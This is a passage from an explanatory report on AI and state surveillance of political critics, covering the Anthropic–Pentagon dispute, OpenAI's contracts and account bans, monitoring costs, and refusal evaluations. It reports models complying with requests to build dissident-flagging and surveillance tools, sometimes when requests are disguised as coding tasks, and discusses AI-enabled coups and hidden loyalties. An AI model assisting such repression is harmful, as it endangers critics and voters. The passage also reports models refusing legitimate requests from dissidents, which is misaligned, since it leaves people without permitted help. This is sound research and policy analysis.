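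Justice Marie-Josée Hogue, who led a public inquiry into foreign interference, concluded in 2024 that interference had not changed which party won in 2019 or 2021, but might have affected a few individual seats, possibly including Chiu's. She criticised the panel's threshold as very high. A campaign that decides one seat may never threaten a national election, so voters there may get no warning. The panel has good reason to be cautious, since a mistaken announcement by five senior officials could do more damage than the operation itself. But the prime minister fills all five officials' posts, so opponents have good reason to be suspicious when the panel's silence helps the governing party.

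Smaller and more frequent announcements reduce this problem. During Canada's 2025 election campaign, a separate task force of officials held regular public briefings, including one about an online campaign against Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate. France's weekly bulletins follow the same approach, which Roche said he had partly borrowed from Canada.

Hogue's final report, published in January 2025, also recommended that Canada consider creating a government body to monitor public online debate for false and misleading information that could affect Canadian democracy. Such a body might have spotted the claims about Chiu earlier, but it would also have to read what Canadians say to each other about their own government. Requiring five officials to agree before they warn voters would not limit what the body collects.

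## Anthropic and the US Defense Department: a supplier's limit on surveillance

In France, Sweden and Canada, the state sets the rules that limit its own monitoring. A company that sells AI to a government can try to add a limit in its contract. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, had included a limit on surveillance in its terms for the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. In early 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic drop the limit. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from all federal business.

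Software that can analyse data about a whole population can also pick out the government's critics, so the dispute tests whether a supplier can prevent that use of its product. Nobody has shown that the department wanted to use Claude to monitor President Trump's opponents, and officials denied any interest in mass surveillance.

### The terms and the ultimatum

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Defense Department's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

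Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest account of what happened next. Anthropic had already relaxed many of its usual restrictions for the Defense Department, which could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare".

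In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar words into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with Under Secretary Emil Michael for three months. He gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, including the one on surveillance. He argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

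On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

The department's last draft appeared to accept the limit, but Amodei said it contained exceptions such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate", according to PPC Land. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the wording would let officials disregard the safeguards "at will". If Anthropic's descriptions are accurate, the department would have decided when the limit applied to it. Anthropic rejected the draft on February 26.

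### Two courts, two answers

The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic under two laws, from 2010 and 2018, that let officials keep risky suppliers out of sensitive systems. A day later Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract they were still negotiating.

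Anthropic went to court in California to challenge the 2010 designation, Trump's order and the contractor ban. It challenged the 2018 designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also noted that the official justification had shifted. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. A week later he had dropped that claim and discussed only the risk of the company tampering with future versions.

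In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the 2018 designation, but said in its order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that Hegseth had made his decision because Anthropic refused to authorise the two uses. On September 25 the court upheld the decision by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, having called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

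The majority's fear has some basis, because training shapes what a model refuses to do and a buyer cannot fully inspect the result. But this is true of every large language model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than its competitors. Anthropic stood out because it had stated its objections openly, and a supplier that had the same objections but kept quiet would have looked safer.

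The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The government may not enforce the wider boycott, but the department may remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

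The department has meanwhile found other suppliers. By May it had signed contracts for classified work with OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI, according to Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026). In September it expected to finish moving all its classified work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

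### Why "lawful" excluded so little

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If he was right, Anthropic's clause would not have stopped the department from doing anything it wanted to do. But many activities that an ordinary person would call surveillance are legal in the United States.

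Officials do not need a warrant to read public posts, and they may also buy data about Americans from commercial brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that an agency that bought huge amounts of such data and had AI analyse it could end up conducting mass surveillance without breaking any law. CDT has sided with Anthropic in court, and a brief by ACLU and CDT (2026) describes how much data the department and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

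Suppose an agency buys phone location records, finds the phones that were at a protest, and matches them to public social media accounts. It then uses a language model to identify which of the owners criticise the president. Each step may be lawful. The First Amendment restricts what officials can do to the people on the resulting list, but those people would have to find out that the list exists before they could invoke that protection.

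The meaning of "lawful" also depends partly on the incumbent, whose lawyers interpret the law for the agencies and whose allies in Congress can change it. A contractual ban stays the same until both sides agree to amend it.

### The terms that rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal on February 27, the day of Trump's order. According to the extract OpenAI published, the department may use its system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and established safety and oversight protocols. xAI had also accepted "all lawful purposes".

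OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal ruled out domestic mass surveillance. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called that claim "misleading at best". Within days OpenAI amended the contract. Under the new text, quoted by Tech Policy Press, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". The text also addresses purchased data. According to Townhall, Altman added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use the service unless the contract was changed again.

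The table applies the published words to four hypothetical uses. A court or a government lawyer might read them differently.

| Use | "All lawful uses" | Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance | OpenAI's amended terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegally intercepting millions of Americans' calls | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Profiling millions of Americans from purchased data | Largely allowed | Barred | Barred if intentional |
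| Tracking the public posts of 200 protest organisers | Often allowed | Unclear, because 200 people may not be "mass" | Barred if it counts as surveillance |
| Picking up Americans' replies while monitoring foreign accounts | Often allowed | Unclear | Allowed if unintentional |

The third use matters most to an opposition. The immigration officials who investigated student protesters in 2025 wrote reports on fewer than 250 people, and Anthropic's clause might not have covered an investigation that small. OpenAI's amended wording looks broader because it omits "mass". But it opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as forbidding only what the law already forbids. It also leaves open what happens to information about Americans that an agency collects unintentionally.

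The public cannot read the full contracts. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages about the four companies' deals through a lawsuit, but many were heavily redacted. One document included a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept (2026) that this was an early draft and the signed contract has no such language, although the site had requested only final documents.

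### What a usage policy can enforce

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes three layers of protection for the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in line with human values, runs software that detects harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy.

The version for national security customers has a much weaker second layer. Software gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company also cannot read the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model already running there. Lin therefore described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit".

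If an analyst had used Claude to profile Americans, Anthropic would have learned of it only from a contractor, an official or a leak. It could then have complained, sued or refused to supply the next model, while the existing one kept working. A written ban still gives military lawyers a reason to say no and reluctant analysts something to cite, but it does little against leaders determined to ignore it.

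Refusals trained into the model are harder to avoid. But a request rarely shows what it is for. A health department measuring confidence in vaccines and an office compiling a list of critics might both ask the model to sort 500 posts by their attitude to a policy. A supplier that relies on trained refusals also risks exclusion, because the D.C. Circuit accepted the fear of such refusals as grounds for it.

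OpenAI, by contrast, provides its models only through the cloud and runs its own safety software, including classifiers, which it says will let it "independently verify" that the department respects its limits. OpenAI also criticised other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies, which is a fair criticism of Anthropic's arrangement. But The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the public cannot check OpenAI's assurances. Even if the classifiers work, OpenAI can object only to uses that break the contract.

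### The accounts that OpenAI banned

A company has much more control over people who use its public chatbot, because it can read their prompts and close their accounts. OpenAI has used this power against users who wanted help with software for monitoring social media.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) described a group of accounts whose activity the company named "Peer Review". The operators had used ChatGPT to write what looked like sales pitches for a social media listening tool. They claimed the tool sent real-time reports about protests in the West to the Chinese security services, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate from China”*.

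In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning another user, possibly in China, who had asked for project plans and promotional material for a similar tool. This "probe" would search X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for political, ethnic or religious content specified by its operator. The user said the tool was for a government client, but OpenAI could not verify this claim, according to Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT*.

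OpenAI's later reports mostly concern propaganda, which calls for some of the same skills as surveillance. In February 2026 the company announced bans on accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented personas to spread criticism of the United States. Their operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several platforms, and used it to extract lists of usernames and polish their work reports.

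OpenAI infers who is behind such accounts from their behavior. In *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025), for example, the users wrote prompts in Chinese and were mostly active during mainland Chinese business hours, which suggests where they worked but not for whom. OpenAI also found that the monitoring cases looked like the work of individuals rather than whole institutions, and it called its evidence a "limited snapshot". An agency that runs its own model would not appear in such reports.

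The bans took ChatGPT away from these users, and the reports told the public that somebody was trying to build such tools, but they probably did not stop the tools. The users had asked for designs and marketing text but had not run any monitoring through ChatGPT, according to IT Brew (2025), so closing their accounts would not have stopped any monitoring. The people behind Peer Review had also used or tried to use a model from another American laboratory. By October 2025 OpenAI was increasingly finding operators who used several AI models, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), and one group it had banned earlier, probably from Russia, had come back.

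OpenAI can catch such users only by monitoring its own customers. Few governments would let a supplier read what their analysts type into a classified system, so company rules against political surveillance are harder to enforce on states than on individuals.

### Whether a company should set the limit

Officials objected mainly to a company restricting an elected government. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Defense Department, "not a tech company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may decline the government's business. But he argues that a company whose AI the military depends on should not reserve control over lawful uses.

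A company could use the same power to help a party it favours, and voters cannot remove its chief executive as they can a president. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. That would be unworkable in a crisis, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

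The reply is that a seller may refuse a sale. An election gives a president authority over the military, but no right to buy a company's product on terms the company rejects. Amodei acknowledged that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. In a brief supporting Anthropic, EFF (2026) goes further, arguing that the First Amendment protects a developer's decisions about which safeguards to build in.

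The reply is convincing as long as the company states its limit before the sale and the government can buy elsewhere, as it could in this case. It would be much weaker if only one company had an adequate model, because that company's terms would then work almost like a law that nobody had voted for. But the same competition also makes a refusal ineffective: seven other suppliers signed, so the department lost time and money when Anthropic refused but still had AI.

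Open-weight models, such as the Llama 2 model that Russia's FSB planned to use, remove the supplier's veto. This addresses the complaint about unelected companies, since no executive can interrupt an operation or rewrite the terms, but it also means that nobody outside the government can refuse. Although a licence can forbid surveillance, the developer is even less likely to detect a breach than Anthropic was.

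Congress could meet both concerns by requiring agencies to get a warrant before they buy or analyse the kinds of personal data they would need a warrant to collect themselves. Elected representatives would then set the limit, and it would apply whichever model an agency used. It would also narrow the uses permitted under the contracts OpenAI and xAI have already signed, because those contracts allow only lawful uses.

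## What more capable AI changes for those in power

Governments have always needed many people to monitor their critics. Some researchers and AI executives argue that advanced AI will remove this need and could help incumbents stay in power for good. They expect AI to make it cheap to read everything citizens write, and governments to depend on far fewer officials who might object. A government could then act on what it learns before its opponents organise.

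Amodei warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that a powerful enough future AI, able to read nearly all electronic communication, could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so, and "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow". Simple arithmetic supports the claim about cost, but the claims about officials and about acting early are much less certain.

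### The cost of reading everything

Suppose a government wants to read every post from a million politically active accounts that each post 20 times a day, or 20 million posts a day in total. A person who spends about seven seconds on each post can read 4,000 in a working day, so the government needs 5,000 readers, roughly the whole staff of Russia's internet monitoring center in 2022. It needs 7,000 to cover weekends. If each reader costs $20,000 a year, the total is $140 million a year.

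A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 60 tokens a post, the same posts contain 1.2 billion tokens. The table is based on assumed prices of $0.10 per million tokens the model reads and $0.40 per million it writes, which were typical of the cheapest commercial models in 2025.

| Task | Tokens a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the posts | 1.2 billion | $120 |
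| Reading the instructions (500 tokens for every 50 posts) | 200 million | $20 |
| Writing a label for each post (5 tokens) | 100 million | $40 |
| Total | 1.5 billion | $180 |

That is about $66,000 a year, or roughly 0.05% of the cost of the human readers. Even a model ten times as expensive would cost less than 1% as much as the readers.

The estimate leaves out images and video, and the cost of obtaining the posts, which platforms may refuse to supply in bulk. It also leaves out the engineers who connect the model to the data. A lack of such engineers was one reason the Russian security service's PAUK project failed, but AI is taking over some of their work. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI models now do most of the programming at leading AI developers, although four years earlier they could hardly program.

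After labelling posts, the government also has to investigate the people who wrote them. Suppose it wants a report on 2% of the accounts, or 20,000 people. If an analyst needs two days for each report, the work would occupy about 180 analysts for a year. An AI agent running on a stronger model, at $5 per million tokens, would cost $100,000 in total if it used a million tokens per report. Many of its reports would contain mistakes, but that might not stop officials from acting on them. US officials revoked Rümeysa Öztürk's visa after their own reviewer had pointed out that the evidence was missing.

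### Officials who might object

People who work for a government can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist about it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this has always limited anyone trying to seize power, because they needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI systems that can do those jobs would remove that limit.

The paper identifies three main dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Somebody could build a hidden loyalty into a system that others trust. A small group could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Amodei's essays make a similar argument about existing autocracies, where repression is limited by what staff are willing to do. He adds that democracies are at risk too, because AI tools need so few operators that leaders could use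 them to get around the usual safeguards.

This argument is strongest for violence. Amodei's main example in the second essay is an automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders which trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. The argument is weaker for monitoring, because monitoring is mostly office work and few officials seem to refuse it. British analysts logged a petition against vaccine passports as part of their routine work. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) helps explain why by arguing that a bureaucracy depends on officials who are morally responsible for what they do, but also rewards them for setting their convictions aside. The sociologist Max Weber's ideal civil servant carried out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". Replacing such a person with an AI agent changes less than replacing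 a soldier who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

Staff sometimes talk to outsiders. A soldier told Big Brother Watch about the British army's work on domestic posts, and an ICE official told The Intercept they feared the agency would hunt for whistleblowers. With fewer staff, there would be fewer such witnesses. But the two big Russian leaks came from hackers rather than employees, and a system that keeps its instructions, data and results in one place could give a hacker much more to steal.

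Some evidence already suggests that surveillance AI reduces the number of people a government employs. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied purchases of facial recognition by local police in China. A year after buying it, police departments were hiring significantly fewer people, and a larger share of recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol jobs. The study did not measure whether the officers who were no longer hired would have refused any orders.

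*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) objects that a regime cannot rely on AI agents either. Loyalty to the party or nation motivates people, but an AI agent can only simulate it, and the state cannot jail an agent that breaks the law. A ruler who handed a whole security service to AI agents would have good reason to worry. The objection matters little for a program that sorts posts, because the program needs only to be accurate enough to be useful.

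### How often models refuse

An AI model might refuse to help with repression, as a principled official would. In *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), the political scientist Andy Hall tested whether five leading models would refuse, using 138 requests. In some, he asked openly for help with a project such as a mass surveillance system. In others, he used euphemisms, spread the request over several messages or hid it in a document. The hardest requests were for an ordinary change to a program whose code was plainly written for an authoritarian purpose.

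Claude and ChatGPT resisted all the open requests, and Gemini resisted most of them. Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. But when the request was a coding task, all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, improved a system for flagging content that criticised government officials. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to improve code for identifying political dissidents, but Hall describes such refusals as very rare. Other language models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human ratings.

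The coding result matters most for a monitoring agency, because its engineers would ask for help with a slow database or a faulty search and would rarely say that they were building a tool of repression.

Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, found much less resistance to plain requests than Hall did. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 surveillance tasks between March and May 2026, including one for a covert audio network in an apartment. The results probably differ because Hall's plain requests had an obvious political purpose, while Hussain's included ordinary technical jobs, such as building a facial recognition system for several cameras. Hussain reviewed every answer by hand but chose the tasks to show a range of possible outputs, so 33 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general.

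Refusals can improve when developers work on them. Anthropic has since begun using Hall's test to train and evaluate Claude, and Opus 4.8 did better than earlier versions, according to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems. But Hall expects a powerful official or the head of an AI company will always be able to get around a model's guardrails.

A government can also choose a model that refuses less. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* describes a later leaderboard for Hall's test on which 18 of 20 models resisted every open request and the other two, both DeepSeek models, resisted none. A government that can run a model on its own computers needs only one capable model that complies. Governments are also building their own, and the training that teaches a model to refuse requests from secret police could be used to make it refuse protesters. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment techniques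 could serve censors, cites reports of state efforts in Vietnam, Russia, Belarus and Iran, among others, to develop models that follow the government's political agenda.

Hall also sets out the case against refusals. A request rarely reveals its purpose, so a model that refused everything somebody might misuse would be useless for most government work.

### Logs and shared access

Because refusals can fail, *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes other safeguards, including placing checks on how insiders use AI systems and giving several independent bodies access to the most capable systems.

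One such check is an audit log that records who made each request, what they asked the model to look for and which data it searched. A body outside the executive needs its own copy, or officials who misuse the system could withhold the record. If a parliamentary committee had received logs from Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit and its contractor, it could have asked within weeks about the search that found the petition. Instead, the public learned of the search after campaigners requested their own data. The log would have to be secure, since it could be used as a list of critics.

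A busy system would produce millions of entries, far more than a committee's staff could read. This is one reason to give legislatures, courts and auditors AI that is as capable as the executive's. An auditor could run a ministry's instructions on posts by supporters of every party, including the governing one, and compare how often the model flagged them. But sharing access with other branches of government helps only if they are independent of the executive. It would achieve little in Russia, where President Putin's supporters control parliament.

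Amodei suggests that courts or a legal panel could have an "off switch" for autonomous weapons. He also wants such weapons to respond to court orders and legislation instead of blindly obeying whoever commands them. A system that monitors political speech could have the same controls, but a judge could only switch it off if the court knew it existed.

Amodei would ban all domestic mass surveillance and stop US agencies from buying bulk data about Americans from brokers, but he supports supplying AI to the military and intelligence agencies of democracies so they can resist autocracies. The Decoder points out that Claude reaches classified networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software ICE uses to track down migrants. This does not break Amodei's rules, but the site argues his products could help strengthen autocracy at home.

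### What surveillance did to unrest in China

Cheap monitoring helps an incumbent hold on to power only if it changes what opponents can do. Beraja and colleagues tried to measure this effect by combining records of unrest in Chinese prefectures (administrative areas below the province) with government contracts for facial recognition. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million contracts.

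When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes the effect of AI hard to measure, because the places with the most AI also have the most unrest.

The researchers addressed this problem by using the weather, which the police do not control. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local weather affects whether people in a given prefecture also take to the streets. The researchers compared how much favourable weather increased unrest in prefectures with different amounts of police AI.

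In a prefecture with an average amount of AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in favourable weather was associated with a rise in unrest of 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, the rise was about 0.69, a quarter smaller. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by about half. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools. The last result makes it less likely that places with AI were calmer only because they were better run.

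This is good evidence that surveillance AI can reduce unrest, but the one-quarter reduction is only weakly significant in the simplest version of the analysis, though it becomes stronger after adjusting for population. The records of unrest also come from a database of news reports, and China censors its news. The results were similar for protests, public demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, so censorship is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

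Beraja and colleagues studied street cameras that recognise faces, and their results may not apply to software that reads posts. They did not measure whether the Communist Party will stay in power longer, and they say they do not think AI is the main source of China's political stability so far.

The purchases also helped the industry grow. Two years after receiving a first police contract in a prefecture with high unrest, companies had produced about 49% more software products, and they became three times as likely to begin exporting. A government that buys such tools to control its own population can therefore improve them and make them easier for other governments to buy.

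### Whether more data makes protests predictable

Software can easily find protests announced online, but predicting unannounced ones is much harder because a person's decision to join depends on what others do.

In an example published in 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how sensitive protests can be to small differences in people's willingness to join. There are 100 people in a square. One will protest alone, another will join once one person has started, a third once two have, and so on, so all 100 end up protesting. But if the second person waits for two others instead of one, the first person protests alone. The two crowds hold almost exactly the same opinions, so a system with perfect data on everyone's opinions could still get the forecast completely wrong.

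Governments usually know much less than that. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work on "preference falsification", the tendency of people under repression to hide what they think. More monitoring gives them more reason to hide it. Amodei would reply that a powerful AI could infer disagreement from other signs. That may be possible, but a government would have trouble checking the inferences because it has no reliable record of people's private opinions.

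A government may be able to prevent a protest without forecasting it, though. In the first version of Granovetter's crowd, detaining the one person willing to protest alone prevents the whole protest. Such people are often easy to identify because they have protested before. An incumbent who knows who the organisers are can pressure them without knowing when the next protest will happen.

### Pressure and selective prosecution

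AI could also make it easier to pressure individuals. At the prices in the table, a model can read a year of one person's posts, 7,300 in all, for about four cents. An official could ask it to find anything that might break a law, embarrass the person or worry an employer. Amodei also fears personalised propaganda from AI agents that get to know someone over years. No government whose monitoring is well documented is publicly known to have automated pressure on critics in this way.

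Selective prosecution means enforcing a law against some people who break it but not others. It works best when the law is so broad that almost everyone has broken it. Until now, the time prosecutors needed to search for an offence has limited how many people they could pursue. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents enforcing the law could give unprecedented legal power to the people who control them, including authoritarian governments that want to stifle dissent.

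Errors add to this power. Even a model that wrongly marked only one innocent post in 1,000, which would be an excellent result, would mark almost 20,000 innocent posts a day. An ordinary account would collect about seven false marks a year, and if the errors fell at random, more than 99.9% of accounts would have at least one. In practice, the errors would cluster, probably among people who write about politics or use sarcasm.

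The usual objection that false positives grow with scale is right, and they are a serious problem for an agency trying to find real threats. But an incumbent who has already decided to go after a particular critic would almost always find something to use in that person's file. The system's errors would then do the government very little harm, as long as no independent court examined them.

### Whether the opposition gets the same tools

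Opponents and journalists also gain from AI, because it can read far more than they could ever hire people to read. If a leak contains 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, a cheap model can read all of them for about $10. A small newsroom could search a ministry's files for orders to monitor critics, and a party could look for fake accounts that attack its candidates.

AI tools are often less helpful to people who oppose a repressive government. Liu and colleagues gave ten models the same political requests set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Models from Chinese developers were much more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. The gap between China and other settings also appeared in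 open-weight models, so people who download them in other countries can encounter it too.

American models have a similar problem. *An Export We Don't Want*, a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, compared requests for political criticism about five countries that punish criticism of the authorities and five that do not. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the others. Tang's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports an example from the study in which Claude agreed to write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one criticising the king of Thailand or China's leader.

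Models also tend to refuse requests for help getting around a rule. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) argue in *Blind Refusal* that this happens even when the rule is deeply unjust or the authority behind it is illegitimate. Developers may have good reasons for this caution, since a model can't easily verify that a government is illegitimate. But a dissident trying to evade a ban may get less help from a model than an engineer maintaining the software that enforces it.

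People can avoid some refusals by rewording a request or switching models. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most were not the hardest to get around. The opposition's greater disadvantage is its lack of information and legal power. A government can combine posts with tax files, phone records and police databases, and it can arrest people, while an opposition party using the same model has mostly public posts and what its members know.

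Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that case. This would help a student fighting deportation or a journalist appealing against a block, but not someone unaware that they are on a secret government list.

### Courts and elections

Even a government with perfect information about its critics can lose an election, because knowing that people are unhappy does not win their votes. Britain's Conservatives lost office in 2024 although officials had spent years monitoring public debate. To keep power against the voters' wishes, an incumbent must also, for example, jail a rival, block opposition media or falsify the count. Turkey has jailed a rival and blocked opposition media, but there is no public evidence that it used AI to choose its targets.

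Independent courts can reverse such measures, but automation could widen the gap between how fast officials act and how fast judges respond. Turkish judges already block accounts in bulk, while a challenge to a block can wait at the Constitutional Court for more than a year. AI could draft thousands more blocking requests in an afternoon. It could draft appeals as quickly, but the accounts would stay blocked until a judge had time to read the appeals.
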